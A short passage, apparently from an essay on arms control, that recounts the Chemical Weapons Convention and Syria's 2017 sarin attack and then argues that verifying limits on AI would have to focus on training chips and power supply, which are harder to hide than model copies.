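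The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further, banning the production and possession of the weapons and setting up inspections. Member states had destroyed all their declared stocks by July 2023. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, dropped sarin on a town from the air in 2017, during its civil war, the convention's investigators concluded. An AI model is easier to hide than a gas factory because a copy fits on a few discs. The thousands of chips and the power supply needed to train one are harder to conceal, so inspections would have to start with those, years before a leader faced ruin.
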